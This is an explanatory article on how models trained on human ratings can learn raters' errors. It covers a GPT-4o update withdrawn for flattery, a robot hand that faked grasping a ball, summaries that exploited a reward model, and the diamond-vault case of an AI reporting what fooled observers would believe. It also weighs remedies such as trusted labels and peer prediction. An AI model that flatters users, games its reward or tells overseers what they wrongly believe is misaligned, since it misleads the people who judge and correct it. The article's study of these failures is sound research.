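Feedback can also make a model worse without any increase in size. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that users had found too flattering. OpenAI later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that had limited flattery. The studies of model size from 2021 and 2022 are therefore a poor guide to newer models, whose behaviour depends heavily on what developers reward.

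### Why a capable student might learn the rater

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be lethal, wrote in 2022 that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". He argued that the best explanation of their ratings therefore includes those errors, and that a system that learns the ratings perfectly and then maximizes them will seek out whatever raters overrate. He concluded that a sufficiently powerful system of this kind would kill its raters.

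Paul Christiano described a related problem in 2015 using two systems that label videos. One predicts what label a person would give, and the other identifies what the video shows. They agree on ordinary videos. But if a video consists of the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple", the first system may answer "apple" because a person might take the bribe.

In 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu extended this to models that have information their supervisors lack. Their main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the AI may have information about the theft that the people don't. When asked whether the diamond is safe, the AI could answer from that information or say what a person watching the video would say. Training rewards both approaches equally as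 long as people judge every training case correctly. When people are fooled during training, only the answer a person watching the video would give matches their labels.

A small calculation shows why it matters that errors are "compactly describable". Suppose a student that understands sarcasm gives the label "praise" a probability of 1% on sarcastic complaints. Each time the company's raters label one as praise, encoding that label with the student's probabilities takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the student adds the rule "if the message is sarcastic, the raters will say praise", encoding the label takes almost no bits. The rule saves about 66 bits over ten such labels and about 6,600 over 1,000. If the best explanation is the one with the shortest total description, it should include the rule once the rule saves more bits than it takes to state. A pretrained model that already represents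 sarcasm may need very few bits to state it. Gradient descent does not calculate description lengths, but the example shows why simple errors and large datasets favour learning to predict what the raters will say, mistakes included.

Some parts of Yudkowsky's argument are better supported than others. The image studies confirm that human errors depend on the input, although on CIFAR-10 the majority of raters was usually right. The earlier argument about separating truth from error showed that the best predictor of ratings reproduces the raters' shared errors, given unlimited labels and a student that can represent anything. Whether ordinary training produces such a predictor is an empirical question.

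Experiments support the claim that maximizing the ratings makes the errors worse. In 2017, Amodei and colleagues described a simulated robot, trained on human judgments of video clips, that learned to hold its hand between the camera and a ball so that it seemed to be grasping the ball. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained language models to write summaries that would score highly on a reward model trained on human comparisons. As they let the models move further from their starting point, the predicted scores kept rising, but people's preference for the summaries rose and then fell. Some of the later summaries contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp".

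People did not like those summaries, so the mistakes came from the reward model, not the raters. The robot hand is the clearer example of a human blind spot, but that system learned from scratch, without pretraining on human behaviour. In a 2022 study of reward models, Gao and colleagues found that larger students did not over-optimize more than smaller ones. None of these results shows how severe the problem would become in systems much more capable than their raters.

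### Demski's argument about the limit

In November 2025, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski argued that weak-to-strong generalization must eventually fail. If a student model can represent its supervisor's behaviour and gets enough labels, it should learn to imitate the supervisor, including its mistakes. In practice the student often does better than that, which Demski compares to learning from a textbook full of typos. A reader who considers only grammatical sentences cannot predict the typos and learns roughly what a corrected book would have taught, but a strong enough reader could learn to predict them.

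A student somewhat stronger than its supervisor may still be unable to imitate it. In Demski's example, a supervisor thinks a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and gives each hypothesis equal probability. If it generates each label separately, the labels look like fair coin tosses. A student that has both of the supervisor's hypotheses and others may still lack the hypothesis that the coin is fair. A reader objected that such a supervisor would never produce a mixed sequence. The example does depend on generating each label separately, but supervisors often label separate messages that way.

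Demski's argument is consistent with the distillation experiments of Busbridge and colleagues, in which larger students at first outperformed their supervisors and then matched them as the training data grew. Demski does not estimate how many labels a student needs before it matches its supervisor, but notes that pretraining data could make imitation start sooner. A student pretrained on a lot of text by its weak supervisor may recognize the style and continue it. Human supervisors easily meet this condition, because people wrote most pretraining text. A large model may therefore predict a human rater's errors more easily than a small model's quirks, which limits what experiments with small-model supervisors can show about human ones.

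### The dispute over noise-robust training

In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue that Zack M. Davis published in 2024, the optimist Simplicia points to experiments by Rolnick and colleagues in which networks learned to classify MNIST digits well from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. Simplicia asks why biased human ratings should then lead to disaster instead of a small loss in performance.

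In the comments, the researcher John Wentworth argued the pessimist's side and gave Yudkowsky's argument as the standard reply. Alex Turner, another AI researcher, answered that the networks had also coped with errors biased towards particular wrong digits. Wentworth replied that the correct label was still at least as common as any wrong one in those tests. If people choose the wrong label more often than the right one, the network should learn the wrong label.

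Turner objected that calling a 1 a 7 in a large minority of cases is also a regular error with a short description, yet it did little damage. This is a fair point against the wording of Yudkowsky's argument, since regularity alone does not make an error harmful. But, as Wentworth answered, the experiment scored only the network's most probable answer, which a large minority of wrong labels rarely changes. We can therefore learn little from the results about inputs like the kettle message, where all the raters agree on the wrong answer. Wrong labels do sometimes outnumber correct ones in real data, as with the pine trees and shrews.

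Turner also cited the experiments of Burns and colleagues, in which larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. Wentworth made a rough estimate from the published charts for a supervisor that is right 60% of the time:

| Supervisor's answer | Share of questions | Student agrees | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 90% | 6% |
| Wrong | 40% | 70% | 28% |

On these figures, the student is wrong on 34% of questions, and on 28% it gives the same wrong answer as its supervisor. Wentworth concluded that learning the supervisor's errors was already the main obstacle to better performance. Another commenter replied that some questions are hard for both models, so the student would have got many of them wrong even after training on true labels.

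PGR gives a way to check this. The student in the estimate scores 66%, six points above its supervisor. If its PGR is 0.5, the same student trained on true labels would have scored 72%, so the weak labels lowered its score by only 6 points. If its PGR is 0.2, it would have scored 90%, a loss of 24 points. Burns and colleagues observed values across this range on their language tasks, so Wentworth's conclusion fits the tasks with low PGR much better than those with high PGR.

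Turner's reading of the trend with size is correct for those experiments, but it may not extend to errors that are easier to learn. When the prompt contained the supervisor's answer, students copied almost everything. According to a further comment in the thread, the disagreement is about how quickly models learn the task compared with the errors, and how both speeds change with size. If larger models learn the task sooner but the errors sooner still, developers would have to stop training earlier as models grow. Performance could then stop improving with size, though it would not necessarily fall.

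### Remedies and what they assume

Methods designed for noisy labels can work well on human errors when most similar examples have correct labels. One such method, DivideMix, treats the examples that a network fits easily as correctly labelled and the rest as unlabelled. In tests by Wei and colleagues, its accuracy fell from 95.4% with the official labels to 92.6% with the labels in the table above, 40.2% of which were wrong. The accuracy of ordinary training fell from 92.9% to 77.7%. With 100 classes, DivideMix reached 71.1%, compared with 55.5% for ordinary training. But it would treat the sarcasm labels as correct, because a network fits consistent errors as easily as correct labels.

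A small set of trusted labels can supply the missing information. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that the success of many methods for learning from weak labels depended heavily on clean examples that researchers had set aside for validation. Training on those examples worked much better than using them for validation, and training on only five per class eliminated most of the sophisticated methods' advantage.

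Trusted labels help only if they are free of the error in question and cover the inputs where it occurs. If 2% of messages are sarcastic and the company calls the senders of 15 messages chosen at random, there is a 74% chance that none of the 15 is sarcastic. The company would need about 150 calls for a 95% chance of including at least one. Looking for sarcastic messages on purpose would take fewer calls, but someone must first suspect that sarcasm is a problem. For work that no person can check, trusted labels may not exist. Northcutt and colleagues recommend giving priority to correct test labels when the budget is limited, since with these people can at least tell which model is better.

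Other proposals, such as the confidence loss of Burns and colleagues, rely on the student's own knowledge. This loss requires good early answers from the student and a rough idea of how common each answer is. EleutherAI set the threshold for a "yes" at the median of the student's latest 32 predictions. If only 10% of messages were complaints, this threshold would push the student to label many ordinary messages as complaints.

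In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen propose peer prediction, which evaluates answers without true labels by how they relate to other participants' answers. They introduce it by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 rotates as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. Many people answer three, but the correct answer is four. They then ask what a random person in the room would say.

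Suppose 80 of 100 people answer three and expect 5% of the others to say four. The remaining 20 know the answer is four but expect only 20% of the others to say so. On average, people predict that 8% will answer four, but 20% do. A rule that picks the answer more popular than predicted would therefore choose four, even though the majority is wrong. The rule works only if some people know the right answer and also know that others get it wrong. If every rater takes the kettle message for praise and expects everyone else to do the same, the rule can't reveal the mistake.

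Demski suggests limiting how much a weak supervisor can change the student's beliefs. Each label would shift the odds of an answer instead of settling it, and later labels would count for less, so their total effect would stay below a fixed limit. Suppose the student starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the kettle message is a complaint. If every "praise" label doubled the odds of praise, four labels would change its answer. If the first label doubled the odds and each later label had half the previous one's effect on a logarithmic scale, the labels could never raise the odds more than fourfold, and the student would still give "complaint" a probability of at least 69%.

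The same limit would prevent correct labels from reversing the student's odds if they had started at 9 to 1 in favour of praise. Choosing the limit therefore requires some idea of how reliable the supervisor is compared with the student. Demski describes the proposal as a target for further theory, with the formal details unfinished, and does not expect it to make superhuman performance or generalization to new kinds of input more likely.
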